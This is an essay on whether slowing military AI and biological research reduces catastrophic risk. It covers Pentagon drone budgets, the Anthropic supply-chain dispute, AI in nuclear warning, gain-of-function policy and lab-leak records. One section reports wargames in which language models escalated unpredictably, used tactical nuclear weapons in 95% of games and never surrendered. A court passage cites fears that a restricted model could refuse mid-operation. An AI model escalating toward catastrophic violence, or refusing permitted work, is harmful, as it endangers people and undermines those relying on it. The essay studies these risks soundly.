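The drone money is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million in 2026. With another $1 billion from the ordinary budget, its funding would grow about 240-fold, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Pentagon classes all of this as research and development, but much of it isn't research in the usual sense, and cutting it would mainly mean fewer drones. It includes $16.9 billion for buying drones and other uncrewed vehicles, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, but only $4.5 billion for the software that lets the machines work together. An official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) said the roughly $70 billion requested for drones and counter-drone systems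 across the whole budget would all go into existing systems and technologies.

Congress may not provide the money anyway. The $102.5 billion depends on a separate budget bill, and Breaking Defense described the prospects for one as dim in April. *Defense, 2027*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, summarises a draft that would give the drone group an extra $3 billion through the regular budget. That is about 6% of what the Pentagon wanted for the group from the separate bill.

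China publishes a total defence budget but no figure for military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021, from Chinese military purchase records, that China was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on it. That estimate is old and leaves out secret contracts, so it doesn't show which country is spending more now. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) report in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that Chinese military writers expect AI to improve almost every part of warfare. In 2019 a Chinese company released an assault drone with a machine gun, reportedly advertising it as fully autonomous.

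### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military relies on companies for general-purpose AI. Anthropic's Claude was the first of the most advanced models to run on classified government networks (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that depending on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

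Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account of the dispute. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and it refused on February 26. In early March he formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

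Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and ruin an important operation. Anthropic argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A model could fail soldiers by refusing to work or by picking the wrong target, and both risks are reasons to test it thoroughly before depending on it.

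Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

The company's refusal caused several months of disruption, but it hardly slowed the military's use of AI and did not cut off its access to advanced models. By September 10, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Michael said that users of Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system, preferred the newer ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. The Pentagon stopped using Claude in October, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

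The designation may also have made other companies less willing to set limits. Anthropic says it has cost the company billions of dollars in business. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the ruling threatens every defence contractor, because a future administration could punish any company that falls out of favour. Other suppliers therefore have a good reason not to raise safety concerns.

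### Autonomous weapons on their own

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Maas and colleagues think these weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, even though their threshold for one, a million deaths across several regions within a few years, is far short of extinction.

Maas and colleagues discuss an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the cost of killing 100,000 people with a swarm of small drones that each target one person. If a drone costs $100 and half of them succeed, the attack takes 200,000 drones, or $20 million. Doubling that to cover delivery brings the total to $40 million. Maas and colleagues doubt that anyone could get enough drones for a global catastrophe. They cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the next decade.

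The war in Ukraine has made that forecast useless. Ukraine alone built well over a million drones in 2024, most of them small and steered by people. Aguirre estimates that killing a million people would take 2 million drones and $400 million, less than 1% of the Pentagon's 2027 drone request. Getting that many short-range drones past any defences and within reach of their victims would be much harder than buying them. Still, a global catastrophe by drone looks more feasible than it did in 2023.

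If it took two drones to kill each person, killing 8 billion people would take 16 billion drones. The world bought about 5 million consumer drones in 2020. An attacker would also have to build and deliver every drone, whereas a virus spreads by itself. The researcher Alexey Turchin, whose work Maas and colleagues review, thinks drone swarms could contribute to the collapse of civilisation during a large war but are unlikely ever to become an existential risk by themselves.

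Drones could do more damage by carrying biological weapons, though most of the danger would then come from the germ. Drones could also help a government kill or control its own population. Maas and colleagues mention repression and genocide as cases that need more study. A dictator normally depends on soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons combined with mass surveillance, the two uses Anthropic refused, would make a dictator much less dependent on soldiers, which could help a dictatorship become permanent.

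### AI and nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues consider AI much more dangerous in combination with nuclear weapons. AI could make nuclear war more likely by affecting what leaders believe and how long they have to decide, even if it had no authority to launch anything.

A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and after officers detect and check it, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. AI could give leaders more time to think by sorting radar and satellite data faster. But if AI also speeds up attacks, or if each side expects the other's computers to react first, leaders may feel they have to decide even sooner.

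False warnings are a second problem. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that anyone would start a war with so few and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

A more accurate system could be more dangerous if people trust it too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's system has a 10% chance of a serious false alarm each year and officers catch 99% of them, so the yearly chance that one gets through is 0.1%. If AI cut the chance of a false alarm to 1% a year, but officers came to trust the system and caught only 80%, the chance of one getting through would rise to 0.2%. If they stayed as sceptical as before, it would fall to 0.01%. The same software could therefore double the risk or cut it by 90%, and testers can't tell which will happen by testing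 the software alone.

AI could also threaten second-strike forces, the weapons a country would use to retaliate after a surprise attack. Submarines and mobile launchers survive such an attack because they are hard to find. If AI could pick them out from sonar recordings and satellite images, a country might launch early in a crisis for fear of losing them. This could happen even if the software didn't work, as long as that country believed it might. An intelligence agency could fund this work from its image-analysis budget, where few people would think of it as nuclear weapons research.

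In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is useful, but it does not cover the systems that warn leaders of attacks or track an enemy's submarines.

As a rough guide to scale, if military AI raised the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century from Ord's estimate of 5% to 6%, and one such war in fifty permanently ruined humanity's prospects, existential risk would rise by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. That increase would be well worth preventing, since it is twice Ord's estimate for all natural risks combined. But his estimate of the risk from AI with the wrong aims is 500 times that increase.

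### What simulated crises have found

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In one 2024 study, eight copies of a model each ran a country for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. A version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual safety training was the most violent.

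Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a similar experiment in early 2026 with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models played 21 nuclear crisis games against each other, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. None of the models surrendered.

Hardly anyone proposes putting these models in charge of a country, and nobody should. The results matter more for the advice that tired officers might get from a model during a real crisis. But a model may respond to the exercise as if it were a strategy game, in which a nuclear strike has no real consequences. A more useful experiment would give human teams the same crisis with and without an AI adviser, then compare how often they escalate and how long they take to decide.

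### The case for slowing adoption

Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that talk of an arms race has persuaded governments to accept military AI that would fail ordinary safety standards.

Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed some of the first methods for deciding how much risk from a technology is acceptable. He proposed that nuclear power should never cause more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim for 0.1. He proposed these limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry doesn't require abandoning safety limits. Starr also thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate a risk and leave the public's representatives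 to decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies are now making both judgments.

They also object to approving a model because it makes fewer mistakes than an average person. AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, and an enemy can learn to cause those failures. A military that adopts insecure models faster than its rival may therefore end up weaker. If so, a country could slow down out of self-interest, without waiting for its rival to do the same.

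American nuclear weapons have to meet a numerical limit on the chance of an accidental explosion. There is no agreed equivalent for language models that summarise intelligence for the people who control those weapons. Pausing adoption of these models until someone sets such a limit would be a much smaller request than halting military AI research, and it would apply to the use of AI that most plausibly threatens civilisation.

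Khlaaf and Myers West base their argument on ordinary deaths and insecure systems, not on existential risk, which they call speculative. Their argument bears on that risk only where an ordinary failure could start a nuclear war or help someone take permanent control.

Slowing particular military technologies also has precedent. Maas and colleagues point out that states have limited blinding lasers, radiological weapons and deliberate changes to the environment, often with more success than people expected. A well-publicised early accident can also slow development by making an army more cautious about the next system.

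### Defence, companies and haste

Much military AI is used for defense or routine work. Dozens of navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for years, because no sailor could react in time. The Pentagon's research agency said that a logistics planning program used in the 1991 Gulf War had repaid 30 years of the agency's spending on AI. A quarter of the 2027 drone budget request would go toward protecting more than 250 sites from drones. Slowing all of this work would lead to more deaths in ordinary wars and do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

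The stronger objection is that military research no longer determines how fast AI advances. A Pentagon official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. If the Pentagon stopped its AI research, it could still buy AI companies' newest models.

A government that cut its own AI research would understand the models it bought less well. Suppose it dismisses its AI researchers, a crisis begins, and its generals demand whatever their rival seems to have. The military would install a commercial model within weeks, with few people left who knew how to test it. The Pentagon's 2026 changeover gives some idea of how this could happen. The department replaced the model in its classified systems within about seven months, during a legal and political fight, and its technology chief judged the result mostly by what users liked and how fast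 the models ran.

This is a good argument for continuing military research on testing, security and reliability, but a poor one for rapid adoption, since its premise is that rapid adoption is dangerous. A government could spend more on finding out how these models fail while waiting longer to put them near weapons.

### Whether warnings make things worse

Some people who worry about AI fear that warning governments will backfire, because a general who hears that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that his country should have it first. Habryka raised a version of this worry about prestigious work on the dangers of AGI. The atomic bomb is a precedent, since the American program grew out of physicists' warnings about a German one. Khlaaf and Myers West make the related complaint that AI companies and safety groups have used existential risk and the race with China to justify putting AI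 into the military faster.

The usual reply is that governments would notice AI's military potential even without warnings about its dangers. In 2016, a Google program beat one of the best human players at the board game Go, and a year later China announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Go victory probably impressed officials more than any essay about extinction. The Pentagon's drone plans cite lessons from recent wars, which officials could learn without help from AI safety researchers. Warnings also persuaded some governments to fund safety work, including Britain's AI Security Institute.

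The reply is convincing for drones, but less convincing for superintelligence. Few generals would have thought of racing to build a technology that didn't exist, but in 2024 a congressional commission recommended that race, a few months after Aschenbrenner's widely read essay predicted a government project. The timing doesn't prove that he caused the recommendation. But his essay combined a warning about losing control of AI with a promise of decisive military advantage, and a government can easily act on the promise and ignore the warning. People who want to avoid provoking a race would do better to stress that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, because governments are less tempted to build a weapon that might turn against them.

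### How much of the 2013 claim survives

Slowing military researchers would probably do little to delay dangerous general-purpose AI, contrary to the commenter's claim. By 2013 the important advances were already coming from universities and companies, and companies now build the most capable models. By Ord's estimates, most of the existential risk comes from general-purpose AI.

The claim is stronger for specific military uses. No company would build software to track another country's nuclear submarines without a government customer, so a government that refused to fund it would probably delay it, at least in its own country. The same applies to autonomous weapons designed for use against civilians. Slowing these projects could reduce existential risk somewhat, unless a rival acting out of fear or ambition cancels the benefit.

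Cutting the military budget would once again slow advanced AI if Congress funds the $46 billion request for AI infrastructure and the military begins training leading models itself. The request would help pay for government-owned computing with a "strategic training core". It equals about 70% of what American companies spent on AI research in 2023, though their spending on data centres is far larger.

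Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is happening. The public description of the $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" is a single sentence about accelerating disruptive capabilities and a note that the details are classified. Congress could require the Pentagon to publish how much it spends on training models, on testing them, and on AI connected to nuclear warning and command, without describing any particular system.

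An incident record would be even more useful. Inspectors with security clearances could log every serious false warning, every case in which an officer overruled an AI system or wrongly followed it, and how much time was left to decide. They could publish yearly totals, as two US senators did in 1980 for false alarms in the missile warning system. If officers caught fewer errors after they began using AI, or had less time to look for them, even people who support military AI should want to slow its use around nuclear weapons. If AI had repeatedly exposed false alarms that people were about to believe, slowing its use would remove a protection against nuclear war.

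## Does protective research in biology create the danger it guards against?

Protective work in biology can rarely be separated from dangerous work the way missile warning can be separated from missiles, because scientists who want to test a vaccine against a dangerous virus often have to grow the virus first. A worker can then catch it or steal it. Some laboratories also do gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed kind makes a germ more contagious or more deadly. Its defenders want to learn which natural viruses are close to becoming a threat, and its critics fear that a laboratory will start a pandemic.

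### Germs that got out

In 1977 a type of flu that had disappeared twenty years earlier began spreading in China and the Soviet Union, and then around the world. Flu viruses accumulate mutations every year, but this one closely matched samples from about 1950, as if it had been frozen since then. It mostly infected people under 26, because older people had already been exposed to its ancestors. A common estimate is that it killed about 700,000 people.

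Many scientists have assumed that a laboratory accident caused the 1977 flu pandemic. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall, who reviewed the evidence in 2015, thought a vaccine trial was the more likely cause. Several countries were testing live flu vaccines at the time, and a prominent Chinese virologist had told an American colleague about a trial that exposed several thousand military recruits to the virus. Nobody has proved either theory, but under both, the pandemic would have come from research that probably aimed to protect people.

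SARS, a deadlier relative of the COVID-19 virus, stopped spreading in July 2003. Over the next ten months, researchers caught it in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The Singapore and Taipei researchers infected nobody else. In Beijing the virus infected nine people, including the researchers, and killed one researcher's mother before health officials contained it.

The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from a weapons plant, so the accident is evidence against offensive programs, not protective ones. It also harmed only people and animals downwind, because anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person.

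Smallpox does spread. The last person to die of it, in 1978, worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, and investigators never settled how the virus reached her. Since the 1980s only the CDC in Atlanta and a Russian state laboratory have had permission to keep the virus. The World Health Organization's member countries have repeatedly put off destroying these stocks, mainly because the United States and Russia want live virus for testing drugs and vaccines. In 2014 workers found forgotten smallpox vials from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and some still held live virus. Destroying the official stocks would eliminate the two most likely sources of an accident, but it would not guarantee that the virus was gone.

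### What the counts leave out

CDC researchers counted 727 reports of theft, loss or release of the most tightly regulated germs and toxins in American laboratories from 2004 to 2010. A "release" here includes any incident that might have exposed a worker. Eleven people caught an infection, but none died or infected anyone else. A 2024 study in *The Lancet Microbe* found published reports of 309 laboratory infections and eight deaths worldwide between 2000 and 2021.

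Both counts are probably too low. The American count covers only germs on an official list, and the worldwide count covers only infections that somebody wrote up. Workers who catch a common illness such as flu in the laboratory may also reasonably assume they caught it elsewhere. Neither count includes the hours people spent handling each germ, so neither gives a rate. Eleven infections in a thousand risky procedures would be a far worse record than eleven in a million.

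### The origin of COVID-19

The Wuhan Institute of Virology collected bat coronaviruses to find out which might infect people, partly with NIH money that came through an American charity. This research was meant to prevent pandemics. If it caused the COVID-19 pandemic, one of the worst in a century, the harm could outweigh that of all the other accidents.

American intelligence agencies disagree about whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a research accident. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, a memo from January 2025, released in June 2026, records three agencies leaning towards a laboratory or research incident, and four others and the National Intelligence Council leaning towards a natural origin. The memo treats both explanations as plausible.

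| Body | Origin it considers more likely | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Research-related incident | Low (2025) |
| FBI | Laboratory incident | Moderate (2023) |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory incident | Low (2023) |
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Natural | Low (2023) |
| WHO expert group | Natural, on the available evidence | None given (2025) |

The 2023 confidence levels may be out of date, because two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments by January 2025, but officials blacked out which ones. Low confidence is also a strong caveat, which in the CIA's case suggests evidence that is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory", according to AllSides' *New CIA assessment claims COVID-19 virus 'probably' came from Chinese laboratory* (2025).

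The WHO group of 27 experts lacked much of the information it needed, according to WHO (2025). CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* that China had not handed over hundreds of early viral sequences or details of safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories, and that other governments had not shown the group their intelligence reports. Global News quotes the WHO's director-general as saying that all hypotheses remain open, including a laboratory leak.

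The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as the true one, a much stronger claim than the agencies' conclusions. In June 2026 the outgoing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released more files in support of that view. But one of the main documents, a May 2020 assessment from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave equal weight to both origins (IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci*). The assessment found that the Wuhan institute had the abilities and research needed for a leak (U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*), but it did not find that a leak had happened.

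Much of the rest is still secret. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, cited protecting intelligence sources and personal privacy among its reasons for withholding parts of the memos. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that in November a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence disputed the office's claim that it can't release more.

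Judging protective research requires estimating the probability that COVID-19 came from research. If the pandemic killed 20 million people, which is near the middle of the usual estimates, even a 10% chance of a research origin means 2 million expected deaths from research, nearly three times the toll of the 1977 flu. At 50%, the figure is 10 million. If COVID-19 did leak from a lab, that would show that ordinary safeguards can fail with a virus able to spread worldwide, though the pandemic came nowhere near ending civilisation.

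### The build-up after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine scientist there, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found the genetic evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion but not enough to prove it.

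Congress responded to the letters by spending much more on biodefence. The NIH's biodefence budget rose from about $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion within a few years. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the number of high-containment laboratories registered to handle the most dangerous germs grew from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, and found that no agency was responsible for working out the total risk.

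Lynn Klotz, a biochemist, and Edward Sylvester, a journalism professor, argued in their 2009 book *Breeding Bio Insecurity* that this expansion had made people less safe. They considered a mass attack by terrorists unlikely, because making and spreading a germ weapon is hard. But each new laboratory gave more people the chance to make a mistake or to do what the FBI believed Ivins had done. As an example with invented numbers, if one approved worker in 100,000 misuses a germ each year, a workforce of 5,000 would produce an attack about every twenty years, and a workforce of 15,000 would produce one about every seven years.

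Klotz and Sylvester also worried about how secret defensive work looks to other countries. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how to defend against it. A foreign government that discovered such a project could easily mistake it for a weapons program and start its own, as the security dilemma predicts.

In 2005, 758 biologists signed a letter to the NIH's director objecting that the agency was neglecting common diseases in favour of rare germs that might be used as weapons. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute in charge of the biodefence money, replied that Congress had added that money for biodefence, so cutting biodefence wouldn't have freed it for anything else.

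Supporters can also point to the vaccines and better laboratories that the money helped pay for. The government spent well over $1 billion on a safer smallpox vaccine, which doctors used against the mpox outbreak of 2022. Defence money helped develop the first licensed Ebola vaccine, and in 2013 the Pentagon's research agency gave Moderna up to $25 million for work on mRNA drugs and vaccines. Better laboratories also help doctors identify a new disease sooner.

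These successes are better evidence against the charge of waste than against the charge of danger. Developers had to test some of the products against live germs in secure laboratories, but they hardly needed more than a thousand such laboratories. Klotz and Sylvester's argument is much stronger against adding laboratories and people than against buying vaccines.

The same distinction matters abroad. The United States has funded more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026). Intelligence agencies had warned that one in Ukraine probably held dangerous germs and that Russian forces might attack or seize it. But some Ukrainian laboratories had kept such germs since Soviet times, and the American program paid to secure them.

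### The flu experiments and the funding pause

Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous work before anyone told them to. In the 1970s, researchers who had learned to combine DNA from different species agreed to put off some experiments until they could hold a conference. Sundaram recounts that, as far as anyone can tell, they kept the agreement, even though no harm had yet occurred. The conference, held at Asilomar in California in 1975, matched safety precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and shaped later regulation, but its organisers left biological warfare off the agenda.

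In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Bird flu had killed more than half of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. A US advisory board asked journals to leave out key details but reversed itself after the researchers revised their papers, and both appeared in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work for about a year.

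Wendy Barclay, a virologist at Imperial College London, argues for such research in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research*. She says that some animal viruses are many evolutionary steps away from spreading among people, and that tracing those steps can help health authorities identify which viruses to watch. She also wants researchers and regulators worldwide to agree on limits. Critics reply that a virus might gain the same ability through different steps, so a watch list based on the traced steps could miss it.

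In the summer of 2014, the CDC may have exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax, and officials disclosed that a CDC laboratory had accidentally contaminated a flu sample with bird flu. The smallpox vials turned up at the same time. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS (another coronavirus) more dangerous. This pause is the closest thing to a test of the 2013 commenter's idea of deliberately slowing government research that might be dangerous.

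The NIH's funding pause initially stopped 21 projects. The NIH later made exceptions for ten, five on flu and five on MERS, after researchers objected that the pause was blocking ordinary work such as finding animals for testing MERS drugs. The other eleven stayed on hold until December 2017, when the NIH lifted the ban and added an extra review, as *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports.

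Little is known about how much research moved elsewhere because of the pause, and there doesn't seem to be a public count of the experiments that went abroad. The government asked privately funded researchers to stop but didn't require them to, and foreign laboratories with their own money could carry on. A Chinese state laboratory had published comparable bird flu experiments in 2013, so the United States had no monopoly on this work.

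In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause didn't cover coronavirus experiments it was funding in Wuhan. It let them continue on condition that the researchers stop and report if a virus grew much better than expected. Critics consider those experiments gain-of-function research, while the NIH has said they didn't meet its definition.

The pause delayed careers and papers by up to three years, but it's hard to name a vaccine or drug that it delayed. Its benefit depends entirely on how dangerous the eleven projects were.

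### Estimates that differ by millions

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, published an estimate in 2014. They began with four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years of high-containment work in the United States, which is about 0.2% per laboratory each year. They then assumed that an infection with a flu virus able to spread between people would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic:

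*0.2% × 5% = 0.01%, and 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%*

Allowing for how deadly the virus might be, they put the average cost at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each laboratory-year.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that his laboratory was much safer than the ones in that record. It had extra physical barriers, its staff were vaccinated against flu, and anyone exposed would receive drugs and go into quarantine. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each of these precautions and concluded that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. In 2012, Klotz and Sylvester had estimated the risk of escapes rather than pandemics.

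| Estimate by | Event | Chance per laboratory-year | One event every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester | Escape | 0.3% | 330 years |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Pandemic | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| Fouchier | Pandemic | Under 0.000000003% | Over 33 billion years |

The two pandemic estimates differ by a factor of at least 3 million. Most of the gap comes from multiplying the safeguards' failure rates. If quarantine, drugs and vaccination each fail independently 1% of the time, all three fail once in a million exposures. But staff can't quarantine or treat someone whose exposure nobody noticed. If one exposure in 100 goes unnoticed, only vaccination can protect in those cases, and all protection fails about once in 10,000 exposures, a hundred times as often.

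Fouchier was right that a record mostly of bacterial infections in other laboratories is a poor guide to his own, but his final figure is still very hard to believe. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that his calculation omits something important, and that the real risk in that case is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure of 0.01%. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100 million per laboratory-year, over 300 times his total. Ord raised the same problem about the wartime ignition calculation.

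During the pause, the NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to study the question. Gryphon compared experiments with one another because the data on human error in laboratories were too poor to give an absolute probability. It found that only a small share of gain-of-function work could add much to the risk of a pandemic.

If each of the eleven projects would have occupied one laboratory for the 38 months of the pause, the government prevented about 35 laboratory-years of work. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers, that avoided a 0.35% to 3.5% chance of a pandemic, as long as nobody did the work elsewhere. Even the lower figure would easily justify delaying eleven projects, but on Fouchier's numbers the pause achieved nothing.

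### The rules since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The NIH then ended funding for such projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest, according to a notice summarised by the University of Maine. The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

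A permanent policy followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. The policy covers any germ, while earlier rules relied on lists.

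A scientist first decides whether a proposal might qualify for review. If so, the scientist and a committee at the same institution write a risk assessment, and a single national review body then has about 90 days to recommend whether the project can go ahead. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists decided that a proposal did not qualify. A laboratory can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years for a violation.

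In NIH's *Announcement* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition of such research. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict, and Gronvall thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease, according to 虎嗅网. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology would prefer investment in safer facilities and training.

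Lipsitch's worry seems justified. The policy's definition depends on whether research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which a footnote requires reviewers to weigh against any help with new medicines. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the ban covers a given flu experiment. The policy also leaves out privately funded research, which officials will consider separately, and most purely computational design of new organisms.

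Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended until the new system is working. If half of them really are tuberculosis studies, the government has so far slowed some widely feared research and a good deal of research that few people feared.

### Mirror life

The policy also bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that natural predators might not be able to digest it. It could then spread through people, animals and crops with little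 to stop it.

The group included researchers who had wanted to build mirror cells. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had received National Science Foundation money for work toward this and gave it up. The warning is more credible because it meant giving up a promising research subject of their own. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody make one unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

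Mirror life is one of the few cases in biology that plausibly involves extinction. Restraint is unusually likely to work here because only a few groups have the skills to make a living mirror cell, and no company needs one for a product. Public money helped start the research, so withdrawing it should slow the research considerably. However, the danger is still theoretical, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

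### Reports that would settle the rate

The argument over laboratory accidents has lasted so long partly because few people can see the records. American institutions must report significant accidents in NIH-regulated genetic research to the agency, usually within 30 days, but outsiders have to request the reports under freedom of information law. In August 2026 the NIH proposed making institutions post every incident report on a public website, even for minor incidents (NIH, 2026). Institutions would also have to use a standard form and tell the NIH about any incident at the two highest of the four biosafety levels, including possible exposures.

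NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the rules from genetic research to nearly all work with germs that infect people, as part of an effort to make oversight more transparent. The public comment period closed in October, and the policy isn't final. It would apply only to institutions with NIH support, so it might not cover some military and private laboratories.

Public reports would give the number of accidents, but to calculate the rate, each laboratory would also have to publish how many people worked with each germ and for how many hours. Staff could give blood samples before they started and every few months afterwards, so that outside testers could find infections nobody had noticed. A scientist who risks five years without funding has a strong reason to keep quiet, so honest reports should carry no penalty, as in the American system that lets pilots report their own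 mistakes confidentially.

Five years of this at 1,500 high-containment laboratories would cover 7,500 laboratory-years, enough to test Lipsitch and Inglesby's starting rate of 0.2%. If that rate is right, about 15 workers would be infected. If the true rate is a hundred times lower, there would most likely be no infections. Investigators could also test the families of infected workers to learn how often the infection spreads at home. Pandemic estimates now rely on a guess for this number.

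If the blood tests found around 15 lab infections, and even one or two had spread to a worker's family, that should persuade defenders of the flu experiments that nobody should make such viruses more transmissible. If the tests found almost none, critics should drop most of their objection about accidents. Their case would then rest on the risk of deliberate misuse by insiders, like the one the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

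## Attempts to calculate the whole balance

Even a complete record of laboratory infections would cover only one harm from research. Judging research as a whole requires weighing the longer lives and higher incomes it brings against a small chance of existential catastrophe. The economist Matt Clancy has made the fullest attempt at this in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), which measures the benefits and dangers in one unit, human welfare. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a program to speed up science, to find out whether doing so was a good idea.

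### A year of science against a year of delay

On the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Clancy gives the example of better peer review making science 10% faster. After ten years, scientists would be about a year ahead of where they would otherwise have been. People would get new medicines a year sooner, but if someone was going to discover a cheap way to engineer viruses, that would come a year sooner too.

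In his model, Clancy makes the same comparison in reverse by asking what would happen if all science stopped for one year. People would lose a year of progress but also delay the "time of perils", a period when the annual risk of catastrophe from technology is much higher than before. Clancy uses the term only for biology. He assumes that from the late 2030s small groups will be able to design viruses deadlier than any in nature, which will add a fixed amount to everyone's annual chance of dying.

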